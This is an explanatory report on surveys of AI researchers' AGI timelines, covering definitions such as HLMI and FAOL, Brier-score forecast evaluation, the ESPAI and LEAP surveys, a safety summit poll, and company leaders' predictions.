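# How many AI researchers expect AGI soon, and how reliable that belief is as a forecast

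## What it means to expect AGI soon, and how a forecast is scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, unlike many earlier AI systems, which did one thing, such as play chess or read handwriting. Several companies say they intend to build it. In surveys, AI researchers and engineers give dates for AGI that range from a few years to centuries away. Governments, investors and AI laboratories plan around these expectations, so it matters how many researchers expect AGI soon and how far to trust their forecasts. Answering either question requires knowing what people are forecasting and how to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

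### Three definitions

The term AGI predates the current boom, and its meaning has changed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, cites a 1997 definition from work on international security that covered systems usable in any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues call the term a "constantly moving goalpost" and compare AI with a well-educated adult.

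Surveys need more exact definitions, and three matter most. Two of them, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among researchers who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording for both. The third comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which published its 2026 wording in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

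| | HLMI | FAOL | AGI in LEAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | Every task, better than human workers | Every occupation, better than human workers | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Physical work | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Cost | Below that of human workers | Below that of human workers | Up to five times that of human labor |
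| Stage | Feasible, even if nobody has adopted it | Feasible, even if nobody has adopted it | Commercially available |

A 90th-percentile professional does better than nine in ten colleagues, and LEAP's standard is how people performed in 2025. A company might sell a system that drafts contracts, writes software and reads scans better than nearly any professional, but costs three times as much and cannot wire a house. That system could meet LEAP's definition but would fail both of ESPAI's. A cheaper system that could also wire a house would fail LEAP's definition if its makers kept it inside the laboratory, but it might meet ESPAI's. LEAP panelists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so they are predicting their colleagues' judgment as well as the technology.

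Respondents to the 2023 survey put even odds on HLMI by 2047 but on FAOL only by 2116, even though the two look almost identical. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours' review *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The meaning of HLMI also varies between surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that an earlier survey, by Müller and Bostrom, used HLMI to mean machines that do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply.

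Sarma and colleagues at the research organization RAND also separate three moments that people confuse when they talk about AGI arriving: when the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when common products and workflows use it; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. The gaps can be long. When American factories electrified, the productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption, although software spreads faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

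### A forecast is a spread of probability

A proper timeline forecast gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year, and this probability is higher for later years. The median is the year when the probability reaches 50%, and the quartiles are the years when it reaches 25% and 75%. A single year such as "2040" doesn't show how certain a researcher is. Someone who gives that answer could be nearly sure of the early 2040s or could be guessing within a range of a century.

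Experts on the LEAP panel, for example, gave a median of 2050 in spring 2026, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. That means a one in four chance of AGI by 2039, a one in four chance that it comes after 2065, and an even chance that it comes between those years. The later half of the spread is wider (15 years against 11), which is common in forecasts of this kind because the date cannot be in the past but has no upper limit.

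LEAP asked experts for those years on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. A median year of 2050 therefore implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rather than 50%, and even odds come somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because medians for a whole group do not multiply exactly.

Respondents in these surveys give only individual points on a probability curve. In ESPAI, as AI Impacts explains, half of the respondents say in how many years they think there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI exists, and the other half give the probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves.

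When the answers are years, analysts prefer the median to the mean because answers have no upper limit, and a few enormous ones can raise the mean far above most people's answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the raw 2023 answers and found that the mean time until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

### Holding the belief, and the forecast of a group

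A person holds the near-term AGI belief if they give at least a 50% chance that AGI arrives within ten years of their answer, which means their median forecast is at most ten years away.

The ten-year window and the 50% threshold are both conventions. Ten years is a round number that fits how people talk about planning, and it is the shortest horizon for which ESPAI respondents give a probability of HLMI. A researcher who puts the chance at 45% does not count as expecting AGI soon, though they may take the prospect as seriously as a colleague at 55%. 80,000 Hours prefers to compare groups by the year in which each reaches a 25% chance. The window also moves forward each year, so someone who settled on a median of 2035 in 2020 did not hold the near-term belief then but has held it since 2025, without changing their forecast.

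Prevalence is the share of a group that holds the belief, and it can differ widely from the group's average forecast. Suppose 100 researchers give AGI within ten years an average probability of 10%, and a researcher counts as expecting it if they give at least 50%. If all 100 said 10%, prevalence is zero. If ten said 100% and ninety said zero, prevalence is 10%. If twenty said 50% and eighty said zero, prevalence is 20%, the highest possible with that average. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether the field agrees that AGI is unlikely or has a convinced minority.

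Medians leave out just as much information. If 30 researchers expect AGI in 5 years and 70 expect it in 60, the median is 60 years, even though 30% of the group expects AGI in 5. The mean is 43.5 years, which none of them expects. If 19 of the 70 switched to the 5-year forecast, the median would still be 60 years, but if 21 switched, it would fall to 5. The median can therefore stay the same for years while many researchers change their minds, then change sharply when a few more do.

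Real survey answers are messier than this but raise the same problem. Among the ESPAI respondents who gave a probability of HLMI within ten years, Adamczewski reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. The 85th percentile was 50%, so at least 15% of these respondents gave a probability of 50% or more. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, he found one group of answers near zero and another near certainty. He recommends that reports of such surveys show the range of individual answers beside the group curve. Earlier analyses had shown only a few randomly chosen individual curves.

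### Who counts as an AI researcher

Measuring the share of AI researchers who expect AGI soon also requires deciding who counts as an AI researcher. The easiest group to define is published authors. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in the previous year at any of six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. This rule provides a list of names and a large sample, but it includes many specialists who work on one kind of algorithm and may seldom think about where the whole field is going.

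Research staff at AI companies are a smaller group who can see models that the public cannot, which helps them forecast. But their careers, and often their money, depend on rapid progress, and people who doubt that AGI is near have less reason to join a company that is trying to build it. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of models and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but that they have a motive to hype and have been too optimistic.

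Engineers build and run the training systems, and many of them publish little or nothing, so a survey of authors will miss most of them. It therefore cannot show whether engineers are more or less likely than authors to expect AGI soon.

Grace and colleagues defined safety research for their respondents as work aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI systems rather than improving what the systems can do. Some safety researchers expect AGI soon because of what they have learned at work, but others took up the work because they already expected AGI soon. The larger the second group, the weaker the evidence that a high prevalence of this belief among safety researchers gives for AGI arriving soon.

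The groups overlap, since a company scientist who works on safety and publishes at a conference belongs to three of them. The term "expert" is broader still. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and people from industry, so their median forecast is not the median forecast of AI researchers.

### Scoring a forecast

Weather forecasters had to work out early how to score forecasts, because they find out every day what the weather was. They look first for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. As Dawid explains in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, if a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 30% probability, about 30% of them occur in the long run.

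In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier checked this on 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell on 7% of the occasions when the stated chance was below 20%, and on only half of those when it was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but they were far too confident when they gave high chances of rain.

Brier also proposed a single number for a set of forecasts. In its common modern form, the Brier score is

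$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

where *f* is the stated probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of five events, and four of them happen. Each of the four adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the one that failed adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 0.80, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.16. A forecaster who was certain of all five scores 0.20, because the single miss adds 1 to the total. One who said 50% every time scores 0.25. If all five events get the same probability, 80% gives the lowest and therefore best score, because that is how often they happened. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything except what they believed.

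A score means little without something to compare it with. The usual benchmark is the base rate, which is how often this kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who knew only that figure and said 30% each time would score 0.21. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095, so they carried a good deal of information beyond the base rate. (Brier's original formula doubles both scores.)

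These methods are hard to apply to AGI. It has no agreed base rate, because nobody has built it before and forecasters have to decide which past cases are comparable. It is also a single event. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, warns that a single probability forecast is generally hard to verify and says to score a set of forecasts instead. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035. The researcher scores 0.09 if it arrives by then and 0.49 if it doesn't. One outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, so neither score shows whether the researcher is well calibrated. Events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten.

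The outcome would still provide some information. If one researcher said 90% and another said 10%, and AGI came, the first would have assigned that outcome nine times the probability the second did, and it would be reasonable to listen to the first more. But this compares only two people on one question, and the result comes too late to help anyone who has to decide now.

Repeating the question every year does not solve this problem. Someone who had said each January from 1957 to 2025 that there was a 1% chance of AGI that year would have a Brier score of 0.0001, which is almost perfect, without having shown any skill. Meteorologists likewise warn that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to score well without knowing anything.

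Forecasts of AGI have to be judged by indirect evidence. The same researchers have also forecast narrower things, such as when a model would reach a given score on a test, and many of those dates have passed. Other evidence comes from the predictions of earlier generations of AI researchers, from other fields whose members believed they were close to a major advance, and from experiments on how well experts forecast in general. Sarma and colleagues caution that a person can be well calibrated on short-range, exactly worded questions and badly calibrated on a long-range, vague one. The question of when there will be AGI is very long-range and vague.

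## Surveys of published AI researchers

The broadest evidence on when AI researchers expect human-level machines comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. The 2023 survey is the largest. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest answers, from December 2024.

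### How AI Impacts runs the survey

AI Impacts surveys only researchers it invites. In 2023 it looked for everyone who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found contact details for around 20,000 of them and wrote to them all. The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on NeurIPS and ICML alone. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and left out risk, so that people who worry about AI would have no special reason to accept. AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each for 15 minutes' work, and sent a notice in advance and many reminders.

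About 15% of the people contacted took part. AI Impacts cites a review of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. So 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size, but nobody knows how far the people who didn't respond would have agreed with those who did.

A larger sample does not solve that problem. A 2025 study by O'Donovan and colleagues had about 4,250 respondents, but only 4% of the researchers they contacted replied. AI Impacts also objects that O'Donovan's team did not make clear how it chose whom to invite, and that it apparently discarded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts has an interest in the comparison because it runs the rival survey, but the difference in response rates is large.

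Each ESPAI respondent sees a random subset of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave forecasts for HLMI (every task) and another 774 for FAOL (every occupation). Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page.

Grace and colleagues told the HLMI group to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the HLMI dates leave out the chance of events such as a world war that halts research for a decade. Without that instruction, a researcher who thought such a disruption likely would give a later date.

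The FAOL group did more thinking before the main question. They first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become automatable, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last. The most common choice was jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field, which 91 respondents named. Another 77 named jobs in the sciences, and 56 named jobs in healthcare.

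The median respondent had worked in their specialty for five years, so about half had started in 2018 or later and had known only the recent period of fast progress. Most said that their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time there than in the first.

### The dates they give

The table shows the year by which the group as a whole gave each event a 50% chance in the first three surveys.

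| Survey | Respondents | Venues | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, respondents as a group also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. A headline that researchers expect human-level AI "by 2047" is based on the HLMI question, and the FAOL question would give a much later date.

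The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave the new date as 2059, which AI Impacts later recalculated as 2060. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, mostly because six years had passed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date moved 13 years earlier. The obvious explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. AI Impacts had also expanded from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

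Other answers in the same survey are a reason not to read too much into the 13-year shift. Respondents also gave dates for narrower tasks, 32 of which had appeared in both surveys. The dates for those 32 moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had concluded from ChatGPT that everything would come much sooner, these dates should have moved further.

Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because the group's probability of HLMI rises slowly from year to year and a modest increase in people's estimates can move the 50% date a long way. If that probability rises by one percentage point a year around the 50% mark, a 13-point increase brings the date forward by 13 years. The probability rises faster for a task that most people expect within a decade, so the same increase moves its date much less.

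Most of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey had at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. They included folding laundry and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a star such as Taylor Swift. Respondents put some kinds of intellectual work much later:

| Task | Years until a 50% chance, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
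| Wire a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 |

The last of these means about 2050. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), gives a median of about 2054 for the December 2024 survey. The two figures may have been averaged differently, so the four-year difference means little. But there is no sign that researchers became more optimistic about AI's progress in mathematics during 2024, and Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. A respondent's date for HLMI depends partly on when they expect AI to do advanced mathematics, so the dates in the table above rest on some expectations that are now badly outdated.

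### How many expect it within ten years

The group forecast could be 2047 with almost any number of researchers expecting HLMI within ten years, because individual answers vary widely. *2022 AI expert survey results* charts the respondents' individual forecasts, and for nearly any year and any probability, someone gave roughly that answer. The larger 2023 sample gave a more precise average, but Grace and colleagues point out that this did not mean researchers had come to agree.

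Researchers don't seem to notice how divided they are. In 2023, 671 respondents estimated how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". Forecasts ranged from a few years to centuries, so many of that 44% must have been mistaken about their colleagues' views. A researcher's impression of what "everyone in the field" thinks is therefore poor evidence of how common a view is, and the forecasts themselves are better evidence.

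Adamczewski's figures, which cover the half of the HLMI group who gave probabilities, are the most useful. At least 15% of these researchers gave HLMI a 50% or greater chance of arriving within ten years.

The mean answer, 18.3%, and the median, 10%, also set a maximum. Call the share who gave 50% or more *p*. The median shows that half of the group gave at least 10%, so the others in that upper half, a share of 0.5 − *p*, gave 10% or more. The lower half gave at least zero. The mean therefore cannot be less than 0.5*p* + 0.1(0.5 − *p*), and since the mean is 0.183:

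$$0.5p + 0.1(0.5 - p) \le 0.183 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le 0.33$$

So between 15% and 33% of this half held the near-term belief about HLMI, and the true figure is probably near the bottom of that range. It could reach 33% only if every believer gave exactly 50% and everyone else gave exactly 10% or exactly zero, which isn't how people answer surveys. If the believers instead averaged 60%, the rest of the upper half of answers averaged 20% and the lower half averaged 3%, the share of believers would be 17%, or about one researcher in six.

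The other half of the HLMI group gave years instead of probabilities, and people who answer this way give earlier dates. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 17 years, compared with 34 for people who gave probabilities. So probably more than one in six of them expected a 50% chance of HLMI within ten years. The share is probably also below half, because their combined forecast reached 50% well after ten years. The combined forecast alone isn't enough to narrow this range.

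If the share in this half was between 15% and 50%, the share across both halves was between 15% and about 42%. About a quarter is a reasonable single guess. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to the full set of anonymized answers, so readers can count the exact share for those who gave years.

A quarter is a sizeable minority, but the median answer was 10%, so half of those who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI by 2033 at 10% or less. Very few people in either group need have been certain, since someone who answers 10% or 50% thinks HLMI might or might not come within ten years.

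The estimate also depends on the definition. HLMI includes physical work, such as wiring a house, so the share who expected a purely intellectual AGI within ten years was probably higher. The share who expected FAOL in that time was surely lower, since the group forecast for FAOL did not reach 50% until 2116. The estimate also describes published authors in late 2023, so it cannot be applied to engineers and predates three years of rapid progress.

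Forecasts also differ by region. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. A sample with a different mix of countries would give a different share of researchers who expect HLMI soon.

### Earlier surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known survey before ESPAI, published as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer was between 2040 and 2050 for a 50% chance, and 2075 for a 90% chance.

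That is earlier than in the first ESPAI, but the milestone was much easier to reach and the sample was different. Müller and Bostrom had 170 respondents, 72 of whom came from conferences on AGI. People who attend such conferences are more likely than most to think AGI is possible and worth working on now. Another 43 came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, and their median was 2050.

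Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*. They asked when machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks, again an easier standard than ESPAI's "every task". Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. Zhang's team also resurveyed some respondents to the 2016 ESPAI. Their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small to rule out chance.

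Three surveys of authors at the same two conferences, in 2016, 2019 and 2022, produced almost the same forecast year (2061, 2060 and 2060), so the expected wait for AGI shortened as time passed. This suggests that researchers' answers depend little on the exact definition, since Zhang's lower bar should have produced an earlier date. The answers also changed little in response to progress in those years, which included the 2020 release of GPT-3, a language model that surprised many people.

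Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, most of whom had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. Unlike a short questionnaire, an interview can establish what a researcher means by AGI and why they expect it when they do. But Gates also presented the researchers with arguments about the risks of AI, which could have changed their answers. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view.

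### Doubts about scaling and support for slowing down

Some surveys that seem to be about when AGI will arrive are about a different question, such as whether current methods will produce it. In a 2025 survey published by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, about three quarters of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

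This is an opinion about method and doesn't include a date. A researcher can think that scaling will fail and still expect someone to find the missing idea within five years. Another can think that scaling would work but that shortages of chips or electricity will delay AGI until 2060. Only the first expects AGI soon, but their answers to the AAAI question would suggest that only the second does.

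It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Todd lists four sources of recent progress: pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data), reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. A respondent who took scaling to mean bigger pretraining runs could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon from the other three. The same answer would be a much stronger claim from someone who had all four in mind.

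Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI thought past AI progress depended on more than scale. Grace and colleagues asked them how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs, such as funding or better algorithms. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and less research effort or less algorithmic progress the least. But they considered all five inputs important, and they disagreed widely about each one. Researchers with this view could easily doubt that scaling is enough without expecting progress to stop.

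*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on the most recent survey in the news, which concerns policy. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable models. People can hold that view without expecting AGI soon, though many who hold it do expect AGI soon. Between 38% and 51% of ESPAI respondents in 2023, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Taken together, respondents to the same survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 24 years. Someone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously could want to slow development even if they expect AGI in the 2040s, because making it safe might take just as long.

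## What AI company staff, safety researchers and expert panels expect

AI Impacts surveys people who have published at a leading venue. Other organizations have asked experts whom governments consult, skilled forecasters, people who work on AI safety, or staff at the companies building the most capable models. These groups are much smaller than the ESPAI sample, and some of their dates for AGI are nearly two decades apart.

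### How the LEAP panel was chosen

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and surveys the same people about once a month to track how individuals' views change. It wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute drew up lists of experts in four professions.

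| Profession | Where the names came from | On the list | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Highly cited AI authors of different ages; authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 |
| Economists | Leading economists, including authors of highly cited work on AI and technology | 773 | 66 |
| Industry staff | Contributors to leading models; employees of AI companies that have raised a lot of money | 1,640 | 57 |
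| Policy researchers | Research staff at institutions prominent in AI policy | 881 | 96 |

The institute also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let members recommend colleagues. By late 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey. The institute sorted them by current employer into policy (119), computer science (76), industry (76) and economics (68). It gives each group equal weight, so computer scientists account for only a quarter of the "expert" forecast.

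LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament funded by the US government. The tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitics, so the title is evidence of general forecasting skill but doesn't imply special knowledge of AI.

The institute pays experts $2,000 a year and gives prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, compared with 15 minutes for ESPAI's questionnaire.

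Only 3.5% of the experts on the industry list took part, compared with 8% to 11% of those on the other lists. People at the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the institute's original target group but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to improve the world, were overrepresented, making up 14% of the target group and 28% of respondents. Many members of the movement worry about AI, and the institute defined ties to it broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

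Murphy and colleagues corrected for both differences by giving more weight to the answers of laboratory staff and less to those of effective altruists. The main results barely changed. But this weighting uses only the answers of staff who replied, so it can't correct the results if those who ignored the invitation expect AGI sooner.

The same limit applies to one of the panel's best-known findings. Murphy and colleagues found that the four professions gave similar forecasts in the first three rounds, with small differences that were rarely statistically significant. This finding is about the AI industry in general. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to show what researchers at the leading companies believe or whether they think much as academics do.

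### LEAP's dates for AGI

The panel made its AGI forecasts in April and May 2026. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the same 80% for the median superforecaster, and a slightly earlier date of 2047.

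Multiplying the two expert figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), and less than that within ten years of the survey. So the typical LEAP expert does not expect AGI soon. The medians do not show how many other experts do, and the institute's summary does not break down the AGI answers by profession.

Panelists were forecasting when half of them would agree that an AI system met LEAP's definition. This may have pushed the dates later, because it would take time to check a system in every occupation the definition covers. A panelist who expects such a system in 2040 but thinks half the panel would need five years to accept it should answer 2045. Panelists could also expect an impressive product to convince their colleagues too early, but that seems less likely with such a demanding definition.

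The institute words its questions this way so that it can eventually score the answers. In 2025, it likewise asked panelists to predict which of three scenarios the panel would say best matched the state of AI in 2030. The average expert gave 23% to the "rapid" scenario, the closest of the three to what some company leaders predict, and 28% to "slow", in which AI stays close to its 2025 level. The blogger titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many panelists probably misread the question.

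Superforecasters seem to expect AGI much sooner than they did four years ago. In 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which included a question on when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. About 30 superforecasters answered, and their group forecast was 1% by 2030 and about 20% by 2050. The 2026 answers imply about 40% by 2047 (0.8 × 0.5), which is double the 2022 figure for a date three years earlier. The experts' forecasts hardly differ between the two projects, at about 45% by 2050 in 2022 and 40% in 2026. The comparison is rough because the questions were different and the 2022 expert group had at most 15 people, but it suggests that the two groups now agree mainly because the superforecasters changed their minds.

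In LEAP's first three rounds, superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall than experts did, but on some questions they now expect faster progress. In spring 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

The panel's experts disagree a lot, as ESPAI's respondents do, and the median doesn't show this. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the spread in expert forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and about half from differences between people. For example, a quarter of experts thought that AI would assist with 9% or less of US working hours in 2030, and another quarter said 30% or more.

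Although these experts expect AGI to arrive late, on average they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity.

The panel's next two rounds, which ran to July 2026, were on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers health, growth and life satisfaction.

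### Leaders in AI safety

People who lead work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed its upcoming attendees. They defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition included physical jobs but did not require employers to have adopted the technology.

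The organizers published the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to share them. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The earliest answer was 2027 and the latest was 2045. Among the 48 who also gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

In the summit survey, 73% of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. Among the published authors who answered ESPAI in 2023, the share was probably about a quarter. The definitions differ, since ESPAI's HLMI requires machines to do every task and the summit's AGI requires only nine jobs in ten. The summit survey also came more than two years later. But some ESPAI forecasts were centuries away, while nobody at the summit gave a date later than 2045.

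Several attendees said they gave later dates because of physical jobs. One expected robot development to be the limiting factor, and would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

Critics of the survey objected that its results depended on who was invited. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to build a career around its dangers, and those who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI are more likely to work in AI ethics and would not normally attend a summit on existential security. One critic added that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had then given them essays by prominent members of the same circle before asking for their opinions.

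The organizers accepted that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the essays. The point about careers is harder to answer.

Safety leaders' median dates fall within a narrow range, but each leader may still be very unsure of their own date. In January 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting very rapid progress, published a forecast for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195.

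### Company leaders

The heads of the leading AI companies have made the most widely reported predictions. Murphy and colleagues summarize them as human-level or superhuman AI arriving between 2026 and 2029, and note that most LEAP experts reject dates that early.

The statements themselves vary more than that, and few of them are proper forecasts:

- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.
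- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which points to the early 2030s.
- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in spring 2025 that AGI was probably five to ten years off.
- Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has given dates around 2028 since at least 2011, and in 2023 he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%.

Only Legg's statement gives a probability and a year, both of which are needed to compare a forecast with a survey. "As early as 2026" gives the earliest date in a range, and a person could say it while thinking 2026 was unlikely. A newspaper that reports it as "AGI by 2026" is presenting a possibility as a prediction.

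OpenAI has also set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can set a target it expects to miss, so this is weaker evidence of belief than a forecast. Still, the target is much earlier than researchers at large expected. The median respondent to the 2023 ESPAI gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours.

Some well-known academics now take a view close to the companies'. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent academics in the field, as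 well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

This date is for the automation of AI research, not for AGI, since an AI that could do all AI research might still be unable to run a hospital or wire a house. The paper gives reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work: it happens on computers, its results are often easy to measure, and AI companies have the data and a strong commercial motive.

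Whether AGI would soon follow depends on what Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same job faster. The main question is whether the extra research would outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

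They describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and training a large model can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Two people could therefore agree that OpenAI will meet its 2028 target and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one expects AI progress to accelerate sharply and the other expects computing power and training time to limit it.

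Not everyone in the industry expects AGI soon. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has long argued that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence. Like the answers to the AAAI survey, his objection is to a method and does not imply that AGI is far off. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Many people in the industry heard this as pessimism, although a median of ten years still counts as a near-term AGI belief and would be considered optimistic almost everywhere else.

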